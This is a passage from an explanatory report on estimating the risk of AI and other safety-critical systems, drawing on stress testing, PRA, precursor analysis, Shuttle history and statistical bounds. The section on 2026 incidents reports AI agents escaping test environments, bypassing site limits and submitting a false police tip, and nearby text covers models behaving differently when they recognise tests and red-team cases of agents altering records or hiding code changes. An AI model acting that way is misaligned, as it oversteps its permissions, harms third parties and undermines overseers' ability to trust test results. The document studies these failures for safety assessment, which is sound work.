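
The Federal Aviation Administration supplied ACAS X as compiled software whose internal state the researchers couldn't see. Their program chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator and returned to an earlier state by replaying the same seeds. This method doesn't require access to the internal state of the software being tested, so a trained model is no harder to test this way than any other program.

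Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 runs for each, and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them, meaning that the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none. The encounters began in positions likely to lead to trouble, and the search program then chose the disturbances, so the 18% isn't a collision rate. The search may also have missed near mid-air collisions in the other 82 encounters.

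With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, conflicting messages between the aircraft led the system to give all three the same climb rate, so they drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem, so the result is good evidence that the search finds real failures but weaker evidence that it finds new ones.

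A search returns individual accidents, which someone then has to group into failure modes. Lee and colleagues sorted theirs by hand into groups such as "the aircraft cross in altitude before the pilot has responded", and found that most had several contributing factors. For larger collections, a program can describe each failure as a row of numbers and group similar rows. If 430 of 500 simulated misses in the invented reactor occurred at low power with slowly falling pressure, an analyst would probably name the group "slow leak at low power". But the program can only group failures by recorded quantities, so if nobody had recorded the power level, the analyst might name the group just "slow leak".

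A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for failures that occur in only one. ACAS X had 28 near collisions that its predecessor avoided, and the predecessor had 39 that ACAS X avoided, each out of 27,000 paths. Developers could use this variant after retraining a model to check whether the new version fails in cases the old one handled.

### What the search can't reach

The aircraft simulator had noiseless sensors, and its pilots obeyed every instruction after a fixed delay. No search of it could have found a collision caused by a noisy sensor or a pilot who ignored an instruction.

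The search also depends on the definition of failure. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) leaves that choice to the user, who might count near misses as well as collisions. For the invented reactor, suppose E contains only the states in which a model gives the wrong answer. The search would never find the accident in which the pressure cycles around its limit, because both models are right at every moment. It could find that accident if E included every run in which the pressure spent more than ten minutes in an hour over the limit.

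The miss distance may also be hard to define. Without one, the program may learn to choose only likely disturbances and never reach a failure, according to Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. They used a different search algorithm, go-explore, which found failures in a simulated encounter between a car and a pedestrian without using the distance between them.

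Even a perfect search returns only the most likely failure path, which can be misleading about total risk. Suppose one plant has a single failing path with probability 10⁻⁸, and a second has a million failing paths with probability 10⁻¹⁰ each. The second plant fails ten thousand times as often, but it looks safer when the two are compared by their most likely path.

### Generated tests and red teams

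Metamorphic testing checks whether a model's answers to related cases are consistent, so it doesn't require knowing the right answer to each case. For example, if the shutdown model orders a shutdown for a simulated leak, it should also order one when the leak is made faster. If it doesn't, at least one of the two answers is wrong. A computer can produce thousands of such pairs overnight. These tests wouldn't expose the mislabeled slow leaks, however, because a model that misses slow leaks but orders a shutdown for fast ones passes every time.

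Text is harder to check with fixed rules, so developers often have one language model test another. The appendix to Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report lists an "automated behavioral auditor" with seed instructions, an auditor prompt and a judge prompt. In this kind of test, the auditor model starts from a short description of a situation and tries to draw out bad behavior, and the judge model grades the transcript. The judge's instructions have the same role as E, so the judge may not flag a harm that they don't describe.

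In red teaming, people or models deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and any new kind of failure they find can be added to the list of hazards. Anthropic published case studies in which agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabeled a transcript or coached a person acting on their behalf. It argues that such examples let others measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. The examples show that these failures are possible, but not how common they are in normal use, because the red team designed the situations to provoke them.

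Outside teams bring different ideas, but their tools limit what they can examine. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, it left out o3-pro because its testing software wasn't compatible with that model.

### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

A driver-assistance system can cause an accident with no part broken, for example when low sun blinds its camera. The automotive standard ISO 21448 (2022) deals with such accidents. It divides driving scenarios into four areas:

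| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Area 1: the car brakes for a stopped truck in daylight | Area 2: low sun hides the truck from the camera |
| Unknown | Area 4: a strange road marking that the software happens to read correctly | Area 3: no example possible, since naming one would move it to area 2 |

Manufacturers shrink area 2 by changing the design, perhaps by adding radar or switching the function off in low sun. They shrink area 3 by discovering the scenarios in it, which then belong to area 2 until a design change addresses them.

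The standard requires an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, not proof that area 3 is empty. The manufacturer sets a criterion, such as causing no more injuries than human drivers do, and derives a target from it, such as a number of hours without dangerous braking. Evidence can come from long drives on public roads, simulations with randomized inputs, cases from earlier products and comparisons with existing systems. The manufacturer must also keep watching for new hazards after the cars are on sale.

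Setting the target in advance makes it harder to stop testing as soon as the results look good. But the test hours are evidence only about the conditions in which the cars drove, so testing in Arizona reveals little about driving in snow. The approach also suits cars better than reactors, because shutdown demands are rare. Engineers could record the shutdown models' outputs for ten years without connecting them to the control rods, but at one demand a year they would observe only about ten demands.

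### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Once a system is in service, a monitor can check whether its inputs resemble the training data. Suppose temperature and pressure in the invented reactor normally rise and fall together, with a correlation ρ of 0.95. Let a and b be their current deviations from average, measured in standard deviations. A common measure of how unusual the pair is, the Mahalanobis distance D, is given by

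D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²).

If both readings are two standard deviations above their means, D is about 2, which is ordinary. If the temperature is two standard deviations above its mean and the pressure is two below, D is about 12.6. Separate range checks on each sensor would pass both cases, but this monitor would flag the second.

However, the shutdown model has 200 inputs (20 sensors with 10 readings each), so the monitor would have to estimate 20,100 variances and covariances. Nearly all the data for these estimates come from normal operation, so the monitor would tend to flag real disturbances, when the model's answer matters most. It would also miss a slow leak if every short stretch of readings looked like normal operation.

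A monitor that checks one reading a second and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 ordinary readings raises more than eight false alarms a day. If each alarm shuts down the reactor, the plant will produce very little electricity, but if the alarms go to the operators instead, the operators will presumably learn to ignore them.

### Precursors and the fault tree

An accident precursor is an event in which part of an accident sequence happened but the remaining defenses worked. The NRC has analyzed such events since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor program, which followed a recommendation from the Lewis group. Analysts take the existing risk model and set the probability of everything that failed to 1. They leave everything that worked at its usual probability of failure, because it could have failed too. The result is the probability that such an event would end in core damage. The NRC counts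 an event as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

Suppose that in the invented reactor's third year, both channels miss a slow leak at low power, and the backup shuts the reactor down before any damage occurs. When the probability that both channels fail is set to 1, the probability of an accident is 1 × 10⁻², because only the backup was left. That is ten times the threshold for a significant precursor.

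The analysts then correct the fault tree, which had treated the failures of A and B as independent. They add one event, "the model misses a slow leak at low power", under the OR gates of both channels. Because the channels share this event, it creates a shorter cut set, {slow leak missed, backup fails}. If 1 demand in 1,000 is such a leak, this cut set contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ accidents a year, a thousand times the original total. The estimated frequency of these leaks also needs revising, because one in the first three demands suggests that they are more common than previously thought. If the earlier belief about their frequency was an exponential distribution with mean 10⁻³, the estimate roughly doubles, and the new total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵ accidents a year.

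The analysts should also check whether a slow leak affects the backup, and whether other plants use the same model.

The calculation also works for a defect even if the protection wasn't needed while the defect was present. If a faulty update disables both channels for 73 days, a fifth of a year, the probability of an accident in that time is about 0.2 × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻³. If someone notices the defect after one day, the probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁵. The added risk is proportional to the time the defect goes undetected.

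A precursor helps only if the right people hear about it. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, and they recovered in time. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island, who had received no clear warning, made much the same mistake with a similar valve.

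### Anthropic's incidents and the false tip

AI companies also had several precursors in 2026. In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an AI platform. Fortune (2026) reported that this prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs, and that the review found three cases in which Claude had reached the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the review missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no further cases as serious as the first four.

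All four occurred in tests built by the same partner, after a configuration error connected the models to the internet. This was a shared cause, as defined in the previous section. The January break-in was a precursor of the other three, the first of which occurred in April, but nobody found it until August.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) groups less serious cases into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around a token or fee to reach data, and using link shorteners to evade limits on a web tool. This clusters observed errors from incidents instead of simulations. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. For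 example, one model submitted a real government form when the practice copy failed to load. A company could therefore generate new tests by making one step of an ordinary task impossible.

The best-known case began on July 18, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page described no suspect. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators.

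According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. Detection therefore took 72 days and notification another 9. The police called the two-month delay unacceptable. They couldn't easily have shortened it themselves, because all they had was an unsigned message among other spam. Anthropic ended the automated test after discovering the tip, so the test may have continued for ten weeks after its first known failure.

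### Which analysis could have listed it

Analysts could not reasonably have been expected to list "Claude sends the police a false tip about a murder", but they could have listed the more general "Claude submits a real form with made-up content". In an STPA, submitting a form would be one of the agent's control actions, and the table has a column for actions that are harmful when given. To fill in that cell, the analysts would have had to count harm to strangers among their losses. An analysis concerned only with the company and its customers might have left it empty.

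An analysis of the agent's permissions would have been quicker. Claude's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. Anyone who asked what the rules still allowed would soon have thought of forms, because they are one of the main ways an anonymous visitor can affect a website. A list of forbidden actions is as likely to be incomplete as a list of hazards, so a short list of permitted actions would have been safer.

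Anthropic had already warned in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that the model sometimes took concerning actions to work around obstacles. Most of the October cases fit that description, and Anthropic calls the behavior "persistence". But the false tip doesn't seem to fit, since Claude met no obstacle and its instructions allowed the form. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that Claude was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. A monitor built on the earlier warning to detect only workarounds could easily have missed the tip.

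The company has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it is confident in its monitoring. When it tested its new measures, they blocked every reported case, which is encouraging but is weak evidence that they would block kinds of cases nobody has reported.

Anthropic described the impact of the October cases as minimal, which is a judgment about outcomes. A precursor analysis would examine the defenses that could have kept a detective from acting on the false tip, and the only one known to have worked is a spam filter. Officials didn't explain why it caught the message, so nobody outside the department can estimate how often it would catch similar ones. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic published more about its near misses than it had to, including faulty test environments that its models exploited without reaching outside systems.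 White House officials now require AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*), but a company can only report incidents it has noticed.

### Tests that a model can recognize

A valve behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but a language model may not. Suppose a model detects that it is being tested in nine tests out of ten, never misbehaves in those, and behaves as it normally would in the rest. The failure rate measured in testing will then be a tenth of the rate in ordinary use.

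The July incidents involved the opposite mistake. The instructions falsely described the setting as a simulation without internet access, and Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that in one case an unreleased model stopped its attack when it recognized that the target was a real organization. Stopping was right, though it means that the model's behavior depended on whether it believed the situation was real. Testers who want to know how a model behaves outside tests therefore need realistic tests, but the most realistic ones, on the live internet, can harm real people.

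Learning from operation is limited because something has to go wrong first. It works well when small failures come before large ones and someone has time to act on them. But the first failure can be a catastrophe, with no precursor to analyze, and many copies of one model can meet the same trigger on the same day, before anyone has read the first report.

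## Estimating the risk from causes nobody listed

A regulator who has to approve a system before its first failure can't wait for precursors, so they need some idea of how much risk the list of scenarios leaves out. Analysts can't quantify the risk from a single unlisted cause, but they can sometimes estimate the total risk from all of them. A good place to start is a machine whose early assessments we can compare with what people learned later.

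### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two of those flights killed their crews. In 1986 hot gas leaked past a rubber seal in one of *Challenger*'s booster rockets, and the vehicle broke apart during launch. In 2003 *Columbia* broke up on its way home because a piece of insulating foam had punctured its wing at launch. Assessments of the chance of losing a crew on any one flight varied widely, as Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett show in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*:

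| Date | Basis of the assessment | Chance of losing the crew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1982 | Engineering judgment | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | A similar approach, with more use of failure data | About 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | NASA's first in-house PRA, limited in scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | An unpublished follow-up | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full-scope PRAs | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

Near the end of the program, Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's latest risk model, which included what the agency had learned in 30 years of flying, to calculate the risk at important earlier flights. Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, gives the results as 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 for STS-133, one of the last. Even the most pessimistic figure from 1982 was therefore too low by a factor of about 80. The PRAs of the 1990s also put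 the risk many times too low, as Williams, Ross and Nieberding point out in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*. The best early estimate was the one from 1983.

The 1 in 12 risk is also calculated, not observed. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th flight. If the risk had been 1 in 12 on every flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been (11/12)²⁴, or about 12%, which is unlikely but plausible. The safe flights seem to have done harm, because Benjamin and colleagues list overconfidence after past successes among the reasons people underestimated both dangers.

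Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and then dropped in steps after the accidents. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, more debris hit the vehicle, and the calculated risk rose by about 80%.

Benjamin and colleagues estimated the missing share by removing the lessons of the two accidents from Hamlin's calculation. They concluded that the actual risk was about five times what a detailed PRA would have given just before *Challenger*, and about three times just before the 87th flight. The factor of five depends on a judgment by one of the three researchers about what analysts in 1986 would have believed. To make it, the researcher substituted modern figures for booster failures and debris strikes.

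A larger problem with using the Shuttle as evidence about unlisted causes is that neither accident had one. Engineers knew that the seals could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the vehicle, but they had put the probabilities too low. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge this and call such risks "underappreciated". Their factor of five therefore combines two errors, omitting a cause and getting the probability of a known cause wrong. The two errors have different remedies, although a decision-maker may not care which one occurred.

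Orr, who worked on the Shuttle's flight software, describes something closer to an unlisted cause. In September 1981, after the first flight, the next crew was practicing an emergency landing in a simulator when all four main flight computers locked up. They ran the same software, which contained an error that took effect only if the third engine failed between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds after the second. A separate backup system took over after ten seconds. The error had been aboard the first flight. NASA later added flight software to the Shuttle's PRA, partly because of Orr's analysis. In the retrospective model, software was the seventh-largest risk on the first flight, at 1 in 600.

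### Turning history into a margin

Uncrewed rockets show a similar pattern. Benjamin and colleagues looked at 19 launch systems that entered service between 1957 and 1999. Among those that flew at least five times, 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with about 7% of all launches. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely explain that a PRA usually describes a mature vehicle, after tests and early flights have removed many of its faults. They estimate the risk of a first flight from the launch record instead.

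The gap between total and known risk varied with the history of the design. For the Soviet Soyuz family, which engineers developed in a great hurry, total risk at the start was about ten times the known risk. For the American Atlas, it was about three times. The Delta rocket had almost no gap because its designers started from Thor, an older rocket whose faults they could already identify from five failures in ten launches.

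Benjamin and colleagues also apply the comparison to reactors. By the end of 2012 the world had seen three core-melt accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, or 1 in 5,000, while the *Reactor Safety Study* had predicted 1 in 20,000. The observed rate is four times the predicted one, but with only three accidents, chance alone leaves that factor anywhere from about 1 to 12. One of the three was also at Chernobyl, a different type of reactor from the two in the study. Three Mile Island is the most instructive case because the study listed the accident sequence but not the control-room instruments that left the operators unable to tell what was happening.

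From this record the three researchers drew up guidelines for the risk that a new system's PRA is likely to miss, as a multiple of the risk it includes:

| Circumstances | Missing risk ÷ calculated risk |
| --- | --- |
| At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, and a risk that has leveled off | 0 |
| New system, familiar technology, little time pressure | About 1 |
| New technology, with only moderate time pressure or with safety ahead of cost | About 2 |
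| New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least as important as safety | About 4 |
| Extreme time pressure, and technology well beyond anyone's experience | Up to 9 |

A decision-maker applies the multiple by tightening the limit. If the highest tolerable risk is 1 in 100 and the multiple is 4, the risk calculated in the PRA must be no higher than 1 in 500, which leaves four-fifths of the tolerable risk for causes the PRA leaves out. NASA's safety advisory panel asked for a healthy margin of this kind in its 2014 report on the agency's next rocket and capsule.

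Adding the margin is much better than assuming that nothing is missing, as a regulator does when comparing the PRA result alone with a limit. But most rows of the table are based on one or two space programs, and they apply only if the PRA did not deliberately leave out anything important. The first row is also easy to misuse for a trained model, because 125 successful uses before retraining may not count as uses of "the same or an equivalent system" afterward.

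### An event called "unknown causes"

*A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2018) adds a single event to the fault tree to represent all unlisted causes. The event is under the OR gate for "the system fails", next to the listed causes, and has no branches below it.

Let P_K be the probability that the system fails from known causes, P_U the probability that it fails from unknown ones, and P_T the total. For an OR gate with two independent inputs,

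P_T = P_K + P_U − P_K P_U.

Subtracting P_K from both sides leaves P_U(1 − P_K) on the right, so

P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K).

If the PRA gives P_K = 0.1 and there is good reason to think similar systems fail with probability P_T = 0.3, then P_U = 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Unknown causes are then about twice as likely to make the system fail as all known causes combined.

In practice both inputs are uncertain, so Everett and Dezfuli gave each a probability distribution with these means and ran a simulation, which produced an average P_U of 0.23. They assumed that P_K and P_U are high or low together, because bad safety management would raise both. This is consistent with the independence in the formula, since bad management can make two failures more likely without either one causing the other.

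Where analysts put the new event matters much more than the small product term. Suppose each channel of the invented reactor has a 1 in 1,000 probability of failing from an unlisted cause. A separate event for each channel adds 10⁻⁸ accidents a year, while one event shared by both channels adds 10⁻⁵, just as with listed causes. If the unlisted cause could also defeat the backup, it belongs at the top of the tree and adds 10⁻³. The same assumed probability can therefore give results that differ by up to a factor of 100,000. Everett and Dezfuli want an event for unknown causes at every level. This is sensible, but analysts must then decide to what extent the unknown causes are shared, and they can't inspect causes that nobody has identified.

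### The completeness factor

A PRA result should also change what people believe about the total. Everett and Dezfuli handle this with a completeness factor,

C = P_K / P_T,

the fraction of the total risk that the analysis found. An analyst who believed that C was exactly 1 would take the PRA result as the total. With C = 0.3, a PRA result of 0.1 points to a total of about 0.33. Since nobody knows C exactly, it gets a distribution too.

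In their example, C has a mean of 0.3, which they describe as roughly in line with NASA's guidelines for new systems built under moderate to significant time pressure, such as the Shuttle. Before the PRA, the estimate of the total risk also has a mean of 0.3. The PRA result is 0.1, and the mean rises to 0.32. It rises even though 0.1 is below 0.3, because anyone who expects analysts to find about 30% of the risk will expect them to report 0.09 when the total is 0.3, and 0.1 is slightly higher than that.

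Everett and Dezfuli show how this could reverse a decision. If the highest acceptable probability of failure is 0.2, the system has about a 96% chance of meeting the limit under the PRA's own distribution, but about a 5% chance under the revised one.

### Where the total comes from

When probabilities are small, the formula for P_U reduces to P_T − P_K. The result therefore depends almost entirely on P_T, which comes from outside the analysis. For a launch vehicle, Everett and Dezfuli can base P_T on history. Failure probabilities have not fallen below about 1 in 200 per launch, so they think it reasonable to doubt that a new design would do better than 1 in 500. They argue that most engineered systems evolve from earlier ones, and that people generally agree on what to expect.

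It is much harder to say which earlier systems the hypothetical shutdown model evolved from. Suppose its listed causes make it fail on 1 demand in 10,000. An engineer who compares it with conventional protection systems might set the total failure probability at 2 in 10,000, which makes P_U, the part due to unlisted causes, about 10⁻⁴. An engineer who compares it with image classifiers might choose 1 in 100, which makes P_U about 10⁻². Neither engineer can tell from the fault tree which comparison is right.

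An engineer can have excellent grounds for expecting unknown causes in a new kind of system, because nobody has used one before, and still have no idea whether those causes double the risk or multiply it by a hundred. So Everett and Dezfuli are wrong that someone with no belief about the total risk would have no grounds to suspect unknown causes. That was their reason for not regarding the need for such a prior as much of a constraint.

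Williams and colleagues estimate total risk without relying on similar hardware. They scored human root causes, such as inadequate testing, in more than fifty past mishaps and used the scores to predict how often a new vehicle would fail. For a retired rocket, the Titan IV with a Centaur upper stage, they predicted a failure rate of 4.5%, and the actual rate was 6.7%. This looks promising, particularly since failures at AI companies have human root causes too. But this is only one test, and the scores for individual causes were well off even though the total was close.

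Assuming a fixed total and assuming a fixed completeness factor can lead to opposite conclusions about whether to make repairs. Suppose the invented reactor has 10⁻⁵ accidents a year from listed causes and a total of 10⁻⁴, so C = 0.1. Engineers then repair most of the listed causes, which lowers P_K to 10⁻⁶. If the total stays at 10⁻⁴, the repairs have not reduced the overall risk, and the share from unlisted causes has risen from 90% to 99%. Holding C at 0.1 instead lowers the total to 10⁻⁵, which implies that the repairs also removed 90% of the risk from causes nobody has found.

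Benjamin and colleagues defend something like the second view. After *Columbia*, astronauts began inspecting the vehicle's surface in orbit, which protected them against damage from micrometeoroids as well as foam. After Three Mile Island, better control rooms helped operators handle many other kinds of accident. They concede that a narrow repair doesn't reduce the risk from other causes. Retraining a model on the particular leaks it missed is probably a narrow repair, so a developer who kept C fixed would be claiming credit for removing faults that are still there.

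A fixed C causes an error in the other direction when analysts improve their list. If they discover a new scenario that adds 10⁻⁵ accidents a year, P_K doubles from 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁵, and so does the estimated total, although the reactor's actual risk has not changed. The analysts ought to raise C to reflect the better list, but there is no rule for how much.

### Counting the failures seen only once

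If a system has already failed many times without disaster, those failures contain information about future ones. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out how to use such information while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published the method in 1953. Ecologists use it to estimate what share of the animals in a forest belong to species they haven't caught.

Suppose a developer has recorded 1,000 failures of an AI system and sorted them into types, and that 20 of the types have occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next failure will be of a type not yet seen is

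N₁ / n = 20 / 1,000 = 2%,

where n is the number of failures and N₁ the number of types seen once.

This estimate works because the next failure stands in much the same relation to the existing 1,000 records as each record does to the other 999. For 20 of the 1,000 records, the type doesn't appear among the other 999. If type i makes up a share pᵢ of all failures and there are n records, the chance that the next failure belongs to a type missing from the records is, on average, Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected number of types seen exactly once is Σ n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, and dividing it by n gives almost exactly that chance.

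The method is appealing because it needs no prior and no similar systems, and its result is easy to turn into a term for a fault tree. If the system fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and 2% of its failures are of unseen types, then unseen types cause about 2 failures in 100,000 demands. Luck could easily have produced 12 or 29 single occurrences instead of 20, which would have changed the 2% estimate to about 1% or 3%.

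The estimate assumes that the next failure will occur under the same conditions as the first thousand. If the company retrains the model, gives it new tools or sells it to hospitals, the old records no longer represent future failures. The estimate also assumes that failures are independent. If one bad update makes 300 copies of a model fail on the same afternoon, the developer gets 300 records of a single type of failure and very little information about other types.

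If developers always eliminate a type of failure as soon as they see it, every type in their records will have occurred exactly once, and the estimated probability that the next failure will be of a new type will be 100%. That estimate is correct, because the recorded types can't recur, but it can't be used to predict whether the next failure will come tomorrow or in ten years.

Classification is perhaps the weakest point. The developer could get an estimate of zero by sorting the same 1,000 failures into five broad types, none of which occurred only once, or an estimate of 100% by giving every failure its own type because no two transcripts are identical. The analyst therefore has to fix the level of detail before counting, and it should be the level at which different types need different remedies. Two analysts should then sort the same records separately, because a disagreement over 20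 cases would be as large as the quantity they are trying to measure.

Even a perfect Good-Turing estimate gives only the unseen types' share of failures, not their share of harm. Suppose an ordinary failure costs $1,000 and an unseen one would cost $10 million on average. The unseen 2% would account for about 99.5% of the expected cost. If unseen failures would cost $10 each, they would hardly matter. The 1,000 records would be the same in both cases, so they can't be used to estimate how severe unseen failures are. Rare types may well be more severe than common ones, since companies have the strongest reasons to prevent severe failures.

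### Testing without a failure

Testing the whole system avoids the problem of classification. A tester can present the shutdown model with realistic demands without knowing why it might fail, so a long enough run without a failure is evidence against both listed and unlisted causes.

If the model fails on each demand with probability p, independently each time, the chance that it passes n demands in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a given p with 95% confidence, the tester needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

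(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For p = 10⁻⁴ the answer is 29,956, or about 30,000 demands without a failure. The 95% means that if the true failure probability were 10⁻⁴ or worse, a run this long without a failure would happen at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the model is good enough, because calculating that chance would again require a prior. If the model fails once, the tester needs about 47,000 demands in total for the same claim. If the developers repair the fault, the count starts again, because the repaired model is a different one.

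The invented reactor has one demand a year, so 30,000 real demands would take 30,000 years. A simulator might produce that many in an afternoon, but the simulated demands have to represent the real ones. If 1 real demand in 1,000 is a slow leak at low power, and the simulator can't produce such leaks, the tests won't show whether the model handles them. The model can pass all 30,000 tests and still fail on 1 real demand in 1,000, which is ten times the supposed limit.

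General-purpose AI, by contrast, faces plenty of demands, and a popular product will receive 30,000 of them in minutes. But a failure probability just under 10⁻⁴ would still allow nearly 100,000 failures in a billion uses. Whether that is tolerable depends on their consequences, which the bound doesn't cover either.

### Very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 describe how little testing can show about software that must almost never fail. In one, Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software that may fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion hours. By the rule above, showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours of testing without a failure. One test machine would need about 340,000 years, and ten thousand machines would need 34. They also found that neither N-version programming nor modeling how software improves as people remove its faults avoids the need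 for impractical amounts of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. Suppose an observer starts with no preference among possible failure rates and then watches a system run for t hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another s hours without one is

t / (t + s).

If s equals t, the probability is one-half. On this evidence alone, a system that has worked for a year has an even chance of working for another, and an observer who wants to be 99% sure that it will work for a given period must already have watched it work for 99 times as long. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that other evidence, such as a careful development process or a mathematical proof, could make an observer more confident, but they doubted that anyone could justify enough extra confidence to cover a gap of several orders of magnitude.

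Conservative Bayesian inference is a partial solution. Researchers at City, University of London and at Adelard developed it for assessors who have some confidence in a system before testing but can't justify a full probability distribution. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. The method then finds the distribution consistent with those beliefs that gives the most pessimistic result after the tests.

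Suppose an assessor of the shutdown model is 90% confident, based on its design and how the developers worked, that it fails on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. The assessor doesn't specify how much higher the failure rate might be in the other 10% of cases. Before any tests, the worst case is that the model fails on every demand if it exceeds the 1 in 10,000 rate. The probability of failure on the next demand could then be as high as 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.1.

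Now the model passes 1,000 representative demands. A model that always fails couldn't have done this, so the worst distribution changes. The doubt does the most damage if it sits at a failure probability b that is high enough to matter but low enough to have had a fair chance of passing the tests. With a = 10⁻⁴ and n = 1,000, the probability of failure on the next demand is

[0.9a(1 − a)ⁿ + 0.1b(1 − b)ⁿ] / [0.9(1 − a)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − b)ⁿ].

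This is largest when b is about 1.1 × 10⁻³, where it is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. A thousand tests have reduced the worst case from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 7,000. Without the assessor's 90%, the same tests would support only a failure probability below 3 in 1,000.

Further testing helps much less. After 10,000 demands the worst case is 1.04 × 10⁻⁴, and it can never go below the 10⁻⁴ in the original statement. Testing also can't make the assessor more than 90% sure of that statement, because the worst distribution for that purpose puts the remaining 10% just above 10⁻⁴, where tests can't distinguish it from 10⁻⁴. The method gets a useful result from a modest claim, but the assessor must first justify the claim, and for a trained model it's hard to see what would support the 90%. Engineers can review the rules in a conventional program and judge how carefully somebody wrote them. With a trained model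 they have mostly test results, and they mustn't use the same results both to justify the 90% and to update the estimate.

### One try, four tries

All of these calculations require a count of separate demands, but AI test scores are often reported in a way that hides it. A typical benchmark asks a model each question once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) examines what happens when a model has to get the same thing right repeatedly. The test, from Google, has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four closely related variants.

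The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers gave credit only for consistent success across repeated runs and variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. When they credited a model for succeeding at least once in several attempts, the most lenient measure, all five scored 100%. The gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent of the 18 models to 80.1 for the least consistent.

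Chance alone would cause some drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, will be right four times in a row only 88.5% of the time. A model that always fails on the same 3% of questions and never on the rest would also score 97% on a single try, but its score would stay at 97% after any number of repeats. An engineer would treat the two very differently, since a vote over repeated runs would help only the first. The perfect scores on the lenient measure suggest that the leading models are closer to the first kind on these questions, since they didn't fail every time on any family.

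The failure rates don't carry over to ordinary use because Kelly and colleagues deliberately selected questions that had caused failures. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries. Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a model that takes no images as input would avoid those.

In a failure-free test, repeats and variants can expose unreliability, but they don't replace new demands. Suppose the developers of the shutdown model report 30,000 tests without a failure, consisting of 300 simulated disturbances with 100 small variations of each. If the variations of one disturbance nearly always pass or fail together, the developers have tested about 300 separate demands. They can then claim a failure probability below 3/300, or 1 in 100, instead of 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000.

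## Best-estimate analysis of an assumed failure

A regulator who can't tell whether the shutdown model fails on 1 demand in 100 or 1 in 10,000 can assume that both channels fail and analyze what happens to the plant. The NRC has required this kind of analysis for digital protection systems since 1993. Its current policy is in a memorandum of May 2023, SRM-SECY-22-0076. NRC staff use *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) to apply that policy when they review an application.

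### From 1969 to the 2023 policy

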